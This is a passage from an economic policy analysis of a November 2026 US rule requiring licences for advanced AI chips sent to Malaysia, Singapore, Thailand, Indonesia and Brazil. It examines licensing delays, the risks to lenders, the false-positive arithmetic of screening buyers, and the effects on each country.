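Zankore had not drawn its loan, and Aolani's loan was meant to pay for its chips, so both probably face the lower costs for now. The servers that Dell and Supermicro could not ship are a cost to whoever owns them. In the CSIS survey, 42 percent of firms reported that licensing delays had led to costs for holding stock. But demand was strong in late 2026, so server makers should be able to sell most of the machines elsewhere.

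### When a delay ends a project

If the loan stays open, the customers wait and the power stays reserved, a delay costs the operator in the example a few million dollars, and it then earns nearly everything it had planned. Losing the project altogether would cost it about $153 million. A 3 percent chance of that loss has an expected cost of $4.6 million, as much as the entire 62-day wait would cost if the operator had not yet paid for the chips.

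The most immediate danger is to financing. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may require proof of a US licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. BIS wants a purchase order with the licence application, so such a buyer has to negotiate an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars before it can draw the money. A supplier with other customers waiting may not hold the chips.

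Two of Reuters' sources added that if a neocloud fails to get its licence, lenders may be inclined to cancel a loan that it has signed but not drawn. Each month of delay costs borrowers less if they have not yet bought their chips, but their banks can withdraw more easily because they have not paid out any money.

Delays can also drive customers away. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that wants local computing power may wait three months for it, but a company with a product to launch will probably rent elsewhere. Purush warned that an operator could lose a major customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest. More than half of the firms in CSIS's survey had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays, though the firms were mostly large American technology exporters, so the result is weak evidence about data centres in Johor.

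Where the grid is short of capacity, a licence delay can put an operator's power connection at risk. The operator can keep the connection by paying for electricity it does not use, which is part of the monthly cost above. If it gives up the connection to save money, or the utility reassigns the unused capacity, it may have to rejoin the queue and wait longer for power than it did for the licence.

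Loans may also remain hard to get after BIS has issued the licences. Singapore loan bankers expected lending for chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, according to Faisal. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings thought operators and lenders would stay cautious about new projects even if the government reversed the rule the next day. These forecasts date from the first days after the rule, when uncertainty was highest, and Faisal knew of no cancelled loan.

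The bankers and analysts Reuters spoke to did not see lenders retreating from the region, because lending to the right borrowers is still profitable. Nvidia has offered some customers financial guarantees and promised to rent computing power from them, which reduces the banks' risk. Borrowers in Asia Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45 percent more than in 2025. But only about two weeks of that period came after BIS announced the rule, so the figure mostly reflects lending before the announcement.

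A year's wait at $2.2 million a month would cost the operator in the example about $26 million, so keeping a project worth $153 million would still make sense. But if the operator's bank cancels the loan in the third month, the operator will have to find new financing before it can use a licence.

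## Honest buyers refused by mistake

Some honest buyers never get their chips. BIS may deny the licence, or Dell may decide that a customer like the Johor company is not worth the risk and never apply for one. Anyone who screens orders will let some diverted ones through and stop some honest ones (false positives). Stricter screening catches more smugglers but also stops more honest buyers, unless the screeners get better information.

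### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose sellers in a region receive 1,000 orders, of which 50 are bound for diversion. Screening catches 80 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 950. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Bound for diversion | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
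| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged orders, 95 (70 percent) are honest, even though the screening clears nine in ten honest orders. Honest orders are so much more common than diverted ones that a tenth of them outnumber the diverted orders caught. If only 10 of the 1,000 orders were bound for diversion, the same screening would flag 107, and 99 of those (93 percent) would be honest.

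The general formula is:

Honest share of flagged orders = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

Here p is the share of orders bound for diversion, d is the share of those that screening catches, and f is the share of honest orders that it wrongly flags. Researchers have only rough estimates of how common diversion is, and those count chips instead of orders. Nobody has published a value for d or f.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) reports that Nvidia halted shipments to whole countries, which amounts to flagging every order from them. In the example, a halt would block 855 more honest orders than screening did. It would also stop the 10 diverted orders that screening missed, or fewer if some smugglers moved their orders to another country.

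Sellers can investigate a flagged buyer before deciding whether to refuse the order. Suppose they visit every flagged buyer's site at $20,000 a visit, and the visits clear nine in ten of the honest buyers but also one in ten of the fronts. For $2.7 million, the sellers would cut the honest orders they refuse from 95 to about 10 and still stop 36 of the 50 diverted orders. This only works if a visit reveals something the paperwork didn't.

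### Which honest buyers look like smugglers

The errors would fall unevenly. Suppose young companies place 250 of the 950 honest orders, and screening wrongly flags 75 of those but only 20 of the 700 from established companies. Young companies would then account for almost four fifths of the errors but only about a quarter of the honest orders.

BIS warned in its due-diligence rule for foundries that newer customers may pose a higher risk of diversion. The warning is reasonable, because smugglers need new companies when investigators expose the old ones, but honest cloud startups are new companies too.

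Two hypothetical companies, both registered in Kuala Lumpur eight months ago, each order $50 million of servers. Each has directors little known in the industry, an offshore holding company and leased space in another company's data centre. One is a start-up whose investors want it to grow while chips are available. The other will send the servers to Shenzhen. A competent front company copies the documents a start-up would provide, so the clearest difference between the two is what happens to the servers after delivery.

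A warning sign is of little use unless it is much more common among fronts than among honest buyers. Suppose 5 percent of buyers are fronts, and 90 percent of fronts are less than two years old, but so are 60 percent of honest buyers. Learning that a buyer is that young raises the chance that it is a front from 5 percent to only about 7 percent. If 40 percent of fronts name a site without enough power and only 1 percent of honest buyers do, that sign alone raises the chance from 5 percent to about 68 percent.

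Honest resellers often buy stock before they have found all their customers, so they cannot name the final users. Front companies also avoid naming final users, so an honest reseller can look like a front.

Companies with Chinese shareholders risk refusal partly because the rules depend on ownership. Under BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China, "corporate structure alone can disqualify" an application from case-by-case review, according to an analysis on JD Supra. A company in Johor with a Chinese parent faced a presumption of denial even for chips that BIS would consider case by case for a buyer in Shanghai. That refusal is deliberate policy, not a screening mistake. A mistake is more likely when a Chinese fund holds a small stake in the buyer and the seller refuses the order to avoid working out whether the stake matters.

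Minority stakes may soon cause more trouble for honest buyers. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security began treating significant minority ownership by a company on the Entity List as a red flag that requires further checks, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). The agency has since suspended the rule, but only until 10 January 2027.

The November 2026 rule is based on ownership, not on where employees come from. A nervous seller may still treat a Chinese founder or chief engineer as a sign of hidden control. Judging by names would be a particularly poor test in Singapore, where about three quarters of citizens are of Chinese descent.

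Buyers in transit countries can do little about their location. BIS says the five named countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" but gives no figure for the risk in any of them. Their governments may also be unable to vouch for honest buyers. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who buys advanced chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

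### Evidence on wrongly refused buyers

No one publishes an error rate for chip screening. BIS does not report how many of the buyers it turns down were honest, and Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro do not publish counts of the orders they refuse. Nvidia had more than halved its list of approved Asian customers by July 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the customers it dropped had done anything wrong.

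The most recent full breakdown of licence decisions is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, which covers all kinds of goods:

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 32,365 | 85 percent |
| Returned without action | 4,998 | 13 percent |
| Denied | 580 | 2 percent |

A returned application does not necessarily mean the agency objects to the buyer. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, approved about 82 percent of nearly 3,000 applications for South Korea over three years and denied only three. It returned nearly all the others because they were incomplete or it needed more information, an official said in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). If BIS returns applications for similar reasons, many of the affected buyers could get a licence by reapplying,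 though they would have to wait again.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives the number of applications and the average wait, but not how many applications the bureau denied. Britain publishes its licensing decisions every quarter, most recently in the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026).

Even a current denial rate would be a poor measure of mistakes, because it depends heavily on policy and can change when buyers' honesty hasn't. Between 2018 and 2023 BIS reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved two thirds of them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). Measured by value, it approved only 38 percent. From April to December 2025 it granted just 16 new licences to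 companies on the list, compared with more than 2,100 during the whole Biden administration.

Officials also decide most applications without checking on the buyer first. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, but only 54 took place before it decided on a licence, or about one for every 565 applications. BIS writes confidential reports on how risky particular foreign buyers are, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that staff at other departments told auditors they could not easily get them. Some had recommended denying an application just to start the dispute process, in which they would receive more information. An honest buyer could therefore face an objection from someone who had not seen the report that would clear the buyer. BIS's licensing division had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose 53 percent in the decade to 2023.

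Audits have concentrated on the opposite mistake, approving applications that should have been refused. The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of 17,801 approved applications for China and found that none broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If that was a random sample, up to about 4 percent of the approvals could still have been wrong. An auditor could use the same method on refusals by taking a sample of denied applications, investigating the buyers and counting the honest ones.

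BIS detention and seizure figures come a little closer to measuring false positives. In fiscal 2025, BIS detained 705 shipments of all kinds and seized 232. If every seizure began as a detention, two thirds of the detained shipments were not seized. Some of those were probably legitimate, but others may have been returned to sellers who lacked a licence.

BIS also keeps an Unverified List of companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. In fiscal 2023 it added 63 companies and removed 83. Some removals probably followed a successful check, but BIS can also move a company from this list to the stricter Entity List.

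Failing a check does not prove diversion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* lists the reasons for unfavourable findings in the State Department's fiscal 2025 arms-export checks. In 55 cases someone refused to cooperate, and in 29 there was damaging information about the foreign party. In another 20 officials could not confirm the order or its receipt, and in five the buyer lacked secure storage. A badly organised company could fail for either of the last two reasons and end up on a watch list.

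Other losses do not appear in the licensing statistics. Several exporters told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some sales because licence timing was too unpredictable, and a fifth of respondents were restructuring to avoid certain controlled products. A buyer may never learn that this is why a seller lost interest. Some companies told the US-China Business Council (2026) that applications had stayed pending for one or two years. These do not count as denials, though the buyer has probably gone elsewhere by then.

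A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and on licence applications, but only applications involving the Entity List or a list of military users, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. The licensing data would therefore not include an ordinary buyer in Malaysia. One trade lawyer told Export Compliance Daily that the reports could make exporters more cautious about applying for those licences.

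### How banks treat risky customers

Researchers have studied a similar problem in banking, called de-risking. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to monitor their customers. A bank can be fined heavily for missing a criminal but usually pays no fine for closing an honest customer's account. Some banks have therefore dropped whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms and charities working in conflict zones, instead of judging each one.

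False alarms are very common. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The institute wanted lighter rules, and a dismissed alert is not always a mistake. Still, the figures show how much checking a rare offence can require.

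Banks also turn customers away in advance. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80 percent of banks near the US border with Mexico limited accounts for customers considered high-risk or did not offer them any, because those customers drew closer official scrutiny.

Labelling a whole country also has a measurable effect. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that countries received up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments after an international standard-setting body publicly listed them for weak controls. The number of payments they sent did not change, and the study found limited evidence of any effect on trade.

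That 10 percent is not a forecast for chips. A company that loses its bank can try many others, whereas a buyer that Nvidia refuses has few equivalent suppliers. Banks can watch an account for years and freeze money later, but a server maker may have no contact with a machine after delivery. Losing several thousand chips is also usually more serious than a single suspicious payment, so chips may justify more caution. Banks and chip sellers are most alike in their incentives, which favour refusal.

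### What a refused buyer can do

A buyer's options depend on who refused it. If Dell declines the Johor company's order, BIS has made no decision, so the company has nothing to appeal. It can show Dell an electricity contract or ownership records, offer a site visit, or try another server maker. But Nvidia can block servers that other companies build, so changing sellers may not help. Unless its contract says otherwise, the company generally has no right to make anyone sell to it.

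A seller unsure about the rules can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Under the regulations this should take 30 days, but it may take longer. BIS has 14 days to complete a simpler task, telling an exporter how a product is classified, and in fiscal 2023 that took 201 days on average.

When BIS itself intends to deny a licence, the regulations set out these steps:

- BIS notifies the applicant, which has 20 days to respond.
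- If BIS does not change its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice.
- The applicant then has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. The regulations set no fixed deadline for the decision.

The applicant is usually the seller, which may not want to fight its regulator over one customer. If BIS leaves the application pending, there is no denial to appeal.

Getting off the Entity List is harder. To list a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved (Federal Register, 2025). An honest company can rebut an accusation about a past shipment more easily than a prediction. It can ask a committee drawn from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, to remove it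 from the list. The committee adds companies by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them. It should vote within 30 days after its chair circulates the request, although members can agree to postpone, and the company cannot appeal the result within BIS.

Courts offer little help, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. BIS listed Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, in July 2020. The company sued a year later, and in July 2022 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the listing.

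BIS sometimes removes companies from the list. In November 2025 it removed one Chinese company and six of its aliases, according to PolicyRisk's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade*. A removal does not by itself show that the original listing was a mistake, since the company may have changed its conduct or owners. BIS publishes no average time for removal.

### Weighing a missed diversion against refusals

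Defenders of strict screening can reply that refusing an honest buyer is a less serious error than approving a diverter. An honest buyer that loses an order may find another supplier, but several thousand diverted chips could help a Chinese developer train an advanced model. Preventing one such diversion may be worth many mistaken refusals, though how many depends on the harm assigned to each error.

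The table compares four levels of strictness for the same 1,000 orders, 50 of which are bound for diversion. The harm from refusing one honest order is set at 1, and H is the harm from one missed diversion relative to that. The figures are again illustrative.

| Screening | Diversions missed | Honest orders stopped | Total harm if H = 2 | If H = 20 | If H = 100 | If H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
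| Loose | 25 | 19 | 69 | 519 | 2,519 | 12,519 |
| Standard | 10 | 95 | 115 | 295 | 1,095 | 5,095 |
| Strict | 2 | 380 | 384 | 420 | 580 | 1,380 |
| Country halt | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

Loose screening does the least total harm if a missed diversion is only twice as bad as refusing an honest buyer. Standard screening is best if a missed diversion is 20 times as bad, strict screening if it is 100 times as bad, and a complete halt if it is 500 times as bad. The halt becomes better than strict screening once the ratio exceeds 285. If only 10 of the 1,000 orders were bound for diversion, that threshold would rise to about 1,500.

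If nobody could screen orders, the only choices would be to stop them all or let them all through, and a halt would be better once H exceeded 19. Good screening therefore makes a halt much harder to justify, while an official who thinks sellers cannot tell fronts from honest buyers has a stronger argument for one.

In the earlier example, refusing a $100 million order cost everyone involved a total of $6 million when chips were scarce and $95 million when they were plentiful. At these ratios, a lasting halt would be better than strict screening only if each diverted order of that size did more than roughly $1.7 billion of harm when chips were scarce, or $27 billion when they were plentiful. No one has a reliable estimate of that harm, though someone who thinks advanced AI could decide a war might believe it exceeds the lower figure.

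The reply also often relies on comparing one very large diversion with many small refusals. If the harm from diversion and the cost of a mistaken refusal both grow in proportion to the number of chips, the same level of suspicion justifies refusing an order of any size. If harm grows faster than order size, weaker suspicion is enough to justify refusing a large order. This is plausible because training a large model takes many chips working together, though smugglers could still combine small orders to reach that scale.

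Checking a large order costs less relative to its value than checking a small one. The danger of a huge diversion is therefore a good reason to inspect large buyers closely, but a weaker reason to refuse small companies without checking them.

Sellers weigh the risk of a fine rather than the harm to the public, so they may refuse an honest order even when the public would be better off if they filled it. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for illegal exports worth $126 million. Bosch, a German engineering group, reported its own violations and still agreed to a penalty of half the value of the goods.

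## Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries named in the November 2026 rule

When Dell refuses the Johor company's order or a bank suspends its loan, Malaysia loses the building work and electricity sales that a new data centre would have brought. The November 2026 rule exposes buyers in five countries to such refusals and suspensions unless they have an American parent. Malaysia's case is the best documented of the five, and the country had bet heavily on data centres.

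### What Malaysia had at stake

By November 2026 Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating, according to Tan. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports the government's figure for their combined maximum power demand, about 23,500 megawatts. That is roughly peninsular Malaysia's peak demand. Existing data-centre capacity is about 1,400 megawatts, or 6 percent of that figure. Many of the planned sites were therefore unlikely to reach full size, with or without a new American rule.

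The investment figures also describe plans. In the first nine months of 2026 the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) approved RM123.5 billion (about $29.5 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment across 86 projects. This was 35.2 percent of all the investment it approved, compared with 0.4 percent in 2021. But approvals had slowed before the rule. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, and subtracting it leaves a much weaker third quarter:

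| Period in 2026 | Data-centre and cloud approvals | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| First half | RM95.8 billion | 44 percent |
| Third quarter | RM27.7 billion | about 21 percent |
| Nine months | RM123.5 billion | 35 percent |

Approvals in the third quarter were 42 percent below the quarterly average for the first half, and the quarter ended seven weeks before the rule took effect. A few very large projects can change these totals substantially, so the fall may mean little. But it is a reason not to attribute the whole difference between approvals before and after November to BIS.

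A cancelled project also costs Malaysia much less than its approved value, because most of the money would be spent on imported equipment. In the earlier example of an 8,000-chip data centre, the building was only about a quarter of the investment. Malaysia would also lose wages, taxes and power sales over the life of the site.

### Who uses the capacity

Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so the exact share of capacity serving Chinese customers is unknown. People in the industry told Teoh the share was about half. Garcia Herrero used known owners and tenants to estimate that more than 45 percent of capacity in Malaysia and in Thailand was linked to China. For Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together, her central estimate is 32 percent of live capacity, rising to 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Her measure counts Chinese-linked owners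 as well as tenants, so it may include some buildings whose customers are not Chinese.

The share of American cloud companies has to be inferred. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimated that under a separate US plan to keep American data centres at home, American companies could relocate about 36 percent of their overseas capacity, and that this would affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's pipeline. These estimates imply that American cloud companies account for about 28 percent of the Malaysian total (10 ÷ 0.36). Local companies and other foreign customers would make up the remaining quarter or so.

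| Customers | Rough share of Malaysian capacity | What the November rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 45 to 50 percent | Operators need a licence to serve them above the threshold |
| American cloud companies | about 28 percent | They can import chips without the destination licence if the exporter files reports |
| Local and other foreign users | about a quarter | They, or the operators that serve them, need a licence for new chips |

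The shares are approximate because Garcia Herrero measured working sites, while Kenanga's figure covers the pipeline. The shares also include all kinds of computing, and a data centre that stores company records or runs websites on ordinary processors may contain no controlled chips.

Still, the split helps separate two costs that are combined in the headlines. BIS meant to restrict the largest group of customers, and operators lose income from that group because BIS extended the control to remote access. The burden on buyers with no Chinese connection falls mostly on the last group, which includes the Johor company and its banks.

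Data centre landlords will bear much of the loss if Chinese tenants leave. Garcia Herrero found that companies built only 16 percent of Southeast Asian data centres for their own use, compared with 48 percent of live capacity in the United States. Outside owners rent out the rest. Bridge and DayOne, whose ties to China are mainly through ByteDance, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the ten largest operators. American private equity firms own four of the ten and are considering selling them, so American investors would bear some of the loss in value.

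### Effects so far

Share prices reacted first, and on 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule, shares in the engineering contractors MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fell by as much as 19.35 percent and 19.51 percent respectively. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) takes these figures from The Edge Malaysia, a business newspaper, and notes that they reflect the day's lowest prices, not closing prices. Investors evidently expected fewer data centres to be built, but one day's lows probably overstate how many fewer.

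YTL Power's group owns the site where Speedmatrix reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. The company had a larger loss, an eighth of its market value or RM5.5 billion, in the trading week that began on 10 November, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. That loss came too early to be a reaction to the announcement.

Bankers told Teoh in the same week that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months. They were waiting for Washington to clarify its position. Part of this delay results from the tightening, because banks were holding back in expectation of a rule. The Megaspeed scandal accounts for another part, but the bankers' remarks don't show how much each contributed.

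By late November the caution was focused more on projects that depend on Chinese customers. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but that these projects could struggle to find funding. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes the same projects as the most exposed, and adds that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

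The most pessimistic estimate comes from an unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a data-centre project in Malaysia. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. This is weak evidence, because he gave an upper limit for a whole region and no calculation. He explained that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. If all those clients left and nobody replaced them, half the capacity would be lost, so his figure appears to be the worst case.

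He also said that operators sign for power early to fix its price, and will pay a penalty if they don't use it. Such contracts are closer to options than commitments. Some would have lapsed without the rule, so the rule would not be the cause of that part of the lost capacity.

Other operators expect less harm. Industry sources told Mustaffa that the exposure would be uneven, because Malaysia also hosts cloud services for social media and online shopping. Data centres with established customers and a wider range of services are better placed than those built to rent AI chips to one Chinese client. The rule partly supports this view, since it exempts commercial recommender systems and its destination requirement does not affect chips already installed. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that data-centre companies also say demand still exceeds supply, but replied that an operator cannot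 sell computing if its chips cannot enter the country.

If other tenants take over the space, Malaysia may lose little. American cloud companies are the obvious candidates because they are exempt. But in November President Trump also announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres overseas. The details are unsettled, and Kenanga does not expect them to become much clearer before 2027. It thinks a complete withdrawal is unlikely, partly because the United States is short of power and some services have to run close to their users. If the plan goes ahead, though, it will discourage the tenants best able to replace the Chinese ones, and make it harder to tell which policy left a building empty.

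Garcia Herrero suggests watching signs such as chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and whether American companies take up the space. A fall in server imports alone would be ambiguous, because a successful crackdown on smuggling would also cause one.

### The Malaysian government's response

In July 2025, more than a year before the rule, Malaysia began requiring a permit for American AI chips that leave the country, after pressure from Washington. It does not require a licence to bring them in. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for permits, so customs officers have to find undeclared chips, which is difficult without a full record of what came in. The permit also has no effect on remote access to chips that stay in Malaysia.

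On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of chips they were bringing in. An honest operator already has this information, so the law would burden it far less than waiting for an American licence.

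The Malaysian government changed its position on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, within days. Johari said on 12 November that he could not see which law would allow an investigation of a company that bought chips for its own data centres. A day later his ministry said it had cleared no company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating the unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

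That day Johari told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule, which was to take effect the next morning. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, and that the United States must supply shipping documents before his government could act. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he sought clarification on the licensing requirements and on providing data-centre services to third parties. The Johor company needs an answer about third-party services before it can safely keep renting to a reseller.

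Johari promised to inform all 117 projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. Local industry leaders wanted help sooner and called for guidance and support, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Ariffin's *US chip curbs* (2026) reports that almost two weeks after the rule took effect, the government was still asking Washington what it meant.

On 24 November, after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry had MIDA advise data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the US listing, which does not by itself forbid landlords to rent the companies space. The ministry called it advice, though The News International calls it an order.

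Johari raised the problem of missing records in parliament on 1 December. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list. His complaint is partly fair, because much of the evidence against particular buyers is in Nvidia's sales records and American investigators' files, and customs officers in Johor cannot inspect companies they don't know about.

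But Malaysia could have collected the names itself by requiring a licence or a simple declaration for imports. The government had chosen to regulate only exports. An American list would also have gaps, because Nvidia often knows the server maker better than the final buyer. That list should improve from now on, because sellers must either apply for a licence to ship to Malaysia or file reports on the exempt American buyers, which will give BIS a record of new lawful shipments. Finding the chips that arrived earlier is harder and would require an inventory of existing data centres.

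Sharing the names would burden honest buyers very little. Malaysian officials would learn what they had bought, which some buyers would dislike for commercial reasons, but it would not delay their purchases. In return, the officials could inspect a site and vouch for its owner, which they cannot do now.

### What Malaysia will and won't accept

In parliament on 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia should go only to the United States, but refused a similar condition for other foreign companies, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. He said Malaysia would not agree to any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and producing chips for their own markets.

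This is less confrontational than it sounds. Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule mainly concerns chips shipped there. The rule also does not forbid Chinese investment in Malaysia. A Chinese company can still build a data centre in Johor, but it needs an American licence for the advanced chips to fill it. Malaysia can therefore keep its promise to Chinese investors, but it cannot supply the advanced chips that many of them came for.

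Anwar had said something similar in an interview published a week earlier. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026) reports that he would respect conditions Washington placed on American companies, but that those conditions would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies.

Trade helps explain why he gave way on American companies, since Malaysia would risk a lot by defying Washington to protect its Chinese tenants. The News International puts Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States at RM233 billion, almost twice the data-centre investment approved in nine months. The United States was also the largest foreign investor in that period, with about RM60 billion across all industries, while China and Singapore each contributed around RM38 billion.

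On 6 December Anwar told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) gives no basis for that number. Most jobs in the Malaysian chip industry are in factories that assemble and test chips, and a running data centre employs few people, so the figure can't be used to estimate the cost of a shortage of Nvidia servers. Anwar also said the situation was under control and talks were continuing. He had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, might raise it with Indonesia's president, and hoped Southeast Asian governments would take a common position.

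### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

BIS gave no figures for the diversion risk in the five countries, and published cases give uneven support for its choice:

| Country | Companies BIS listed in November | Other published signs of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Swiftdata | Freight forwarders named as final buyers by ALX Solutions; three arrests over $390 million of servers |
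| Malaysia | Speedmatrix, MSFusion | False end users in the Janford Realtor case; a gap of more than $3 billion in server trade figures |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) | False end users in Operation Gatekeeper and the Janford Realtor case |
| Indonesia | PT Megaspeed International | None in the cases described so far |
| Brazil | None | None in the cases described so far |

BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry objected that the company was neither registered nor operating there. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed. C4ADS traced shipments to China through Vietnam and India, two countries the rule does not name.

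BIS may have confidential evidence, or it may have named countries that smugglers were likely to use next. Stopping smuggling through Malaysia alone would have encouraged smugglers to move to Indonesia. That is a reasonable argument for including a neighbouring country, but a weaker one for including Brazil. The choice of countries matters to honest buyers because where diversion is rarer, a larger share of flagged orders will be legitimate.

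**Singapore** reacted more quietly than Malaysia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that two ministries were studying the rule, consulting companies and the US authorities, and seeking ways to give Singapore businesses "trusted access" to the technology. The phrase suggests Singapore hopes for easier treatment of companies it can vouch for. On 12 November, its authorities also complained that their American counterparts had given them little help with information in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

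Much of Singapore's exposure is financial. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans, which several banks share, for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31 percent, or about $15 billion, and she expects those in Singapore and Malaysia to suffer. She found only $3.6 billion of lending by Chinese and Southeast Asian banks to projects that earn more than 80 percent of their revenue from China-linked customers. She warns that this figure is low because data are scarce.

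**Thailand**, like Malaysia, depends on China-linked capacity. It has also attracted American money, including a $1 billion pledge from Google in 2024 for data centres and cloud services.

In **Indonesia**, the rule exempts Microsoft from the new destination licence but not Zankore, the Indonesian neocloud whose loan has stalled. Microsoft promised in 2024 to spend $1.7 billion on cloud and AI facilities in the country. Indonesia may end up with as much computing power as before, but with less of it owned by Indonesian companies.

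**Brazil** is far from the smuggling routes in the published cases. Microsoft pledged $2.7 billion there in 2024, and TikTok has announced plans for a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok's Chinese ownership might explain some of Washington's interest, but BIS did not need to name Brazil to regulate that project, because the control on data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies applies everywhere. The destination requirement adds a burden mainly for Brazilian buyers unconnected to the TikTok project.

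### Whether strict rules protect a hub's reputation

Strict rules can also benefit some of the people who bear these costs. If lenders and cloud customers come to see Malaysia as a smuggling route, they will demand better terms from every operator there to cover the risk, or stay away. The banker who spoke to Teoh said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". The Johor company could show its bank a BIS licence, which a Malaysian front company would find harder to get. Johari made this argument briefly on 18 November, when he said the rule would give investors and partners "clear direction".

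A licence could save an operator more in interest than it loses by waiting for approval. Suppose the 8,000-chip data centre borrows its full cost of $393 million for five years, and the bank charges half a percentage point less because the operator has a licence. The operator saves about $10 million in interest. In the earlier table, if it had not yet paid for the chips, a 90-day wait for the licence cost it $7 million, which is less than it would save. A 180-day wait cost $13 million, which is more. The half point is a guess, but the example suggests that whether a licence is worth the wait depends largely on how fast BIS issues it.

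The same rule might protect these countries' reputations, but it also damages them because BIS has publicly described the countries as risky. Honest operators in Johor are now labelled much as if they were in a country with weak money-laundering controls, and an operator without a licence looks worse than it did in October, before the rule.

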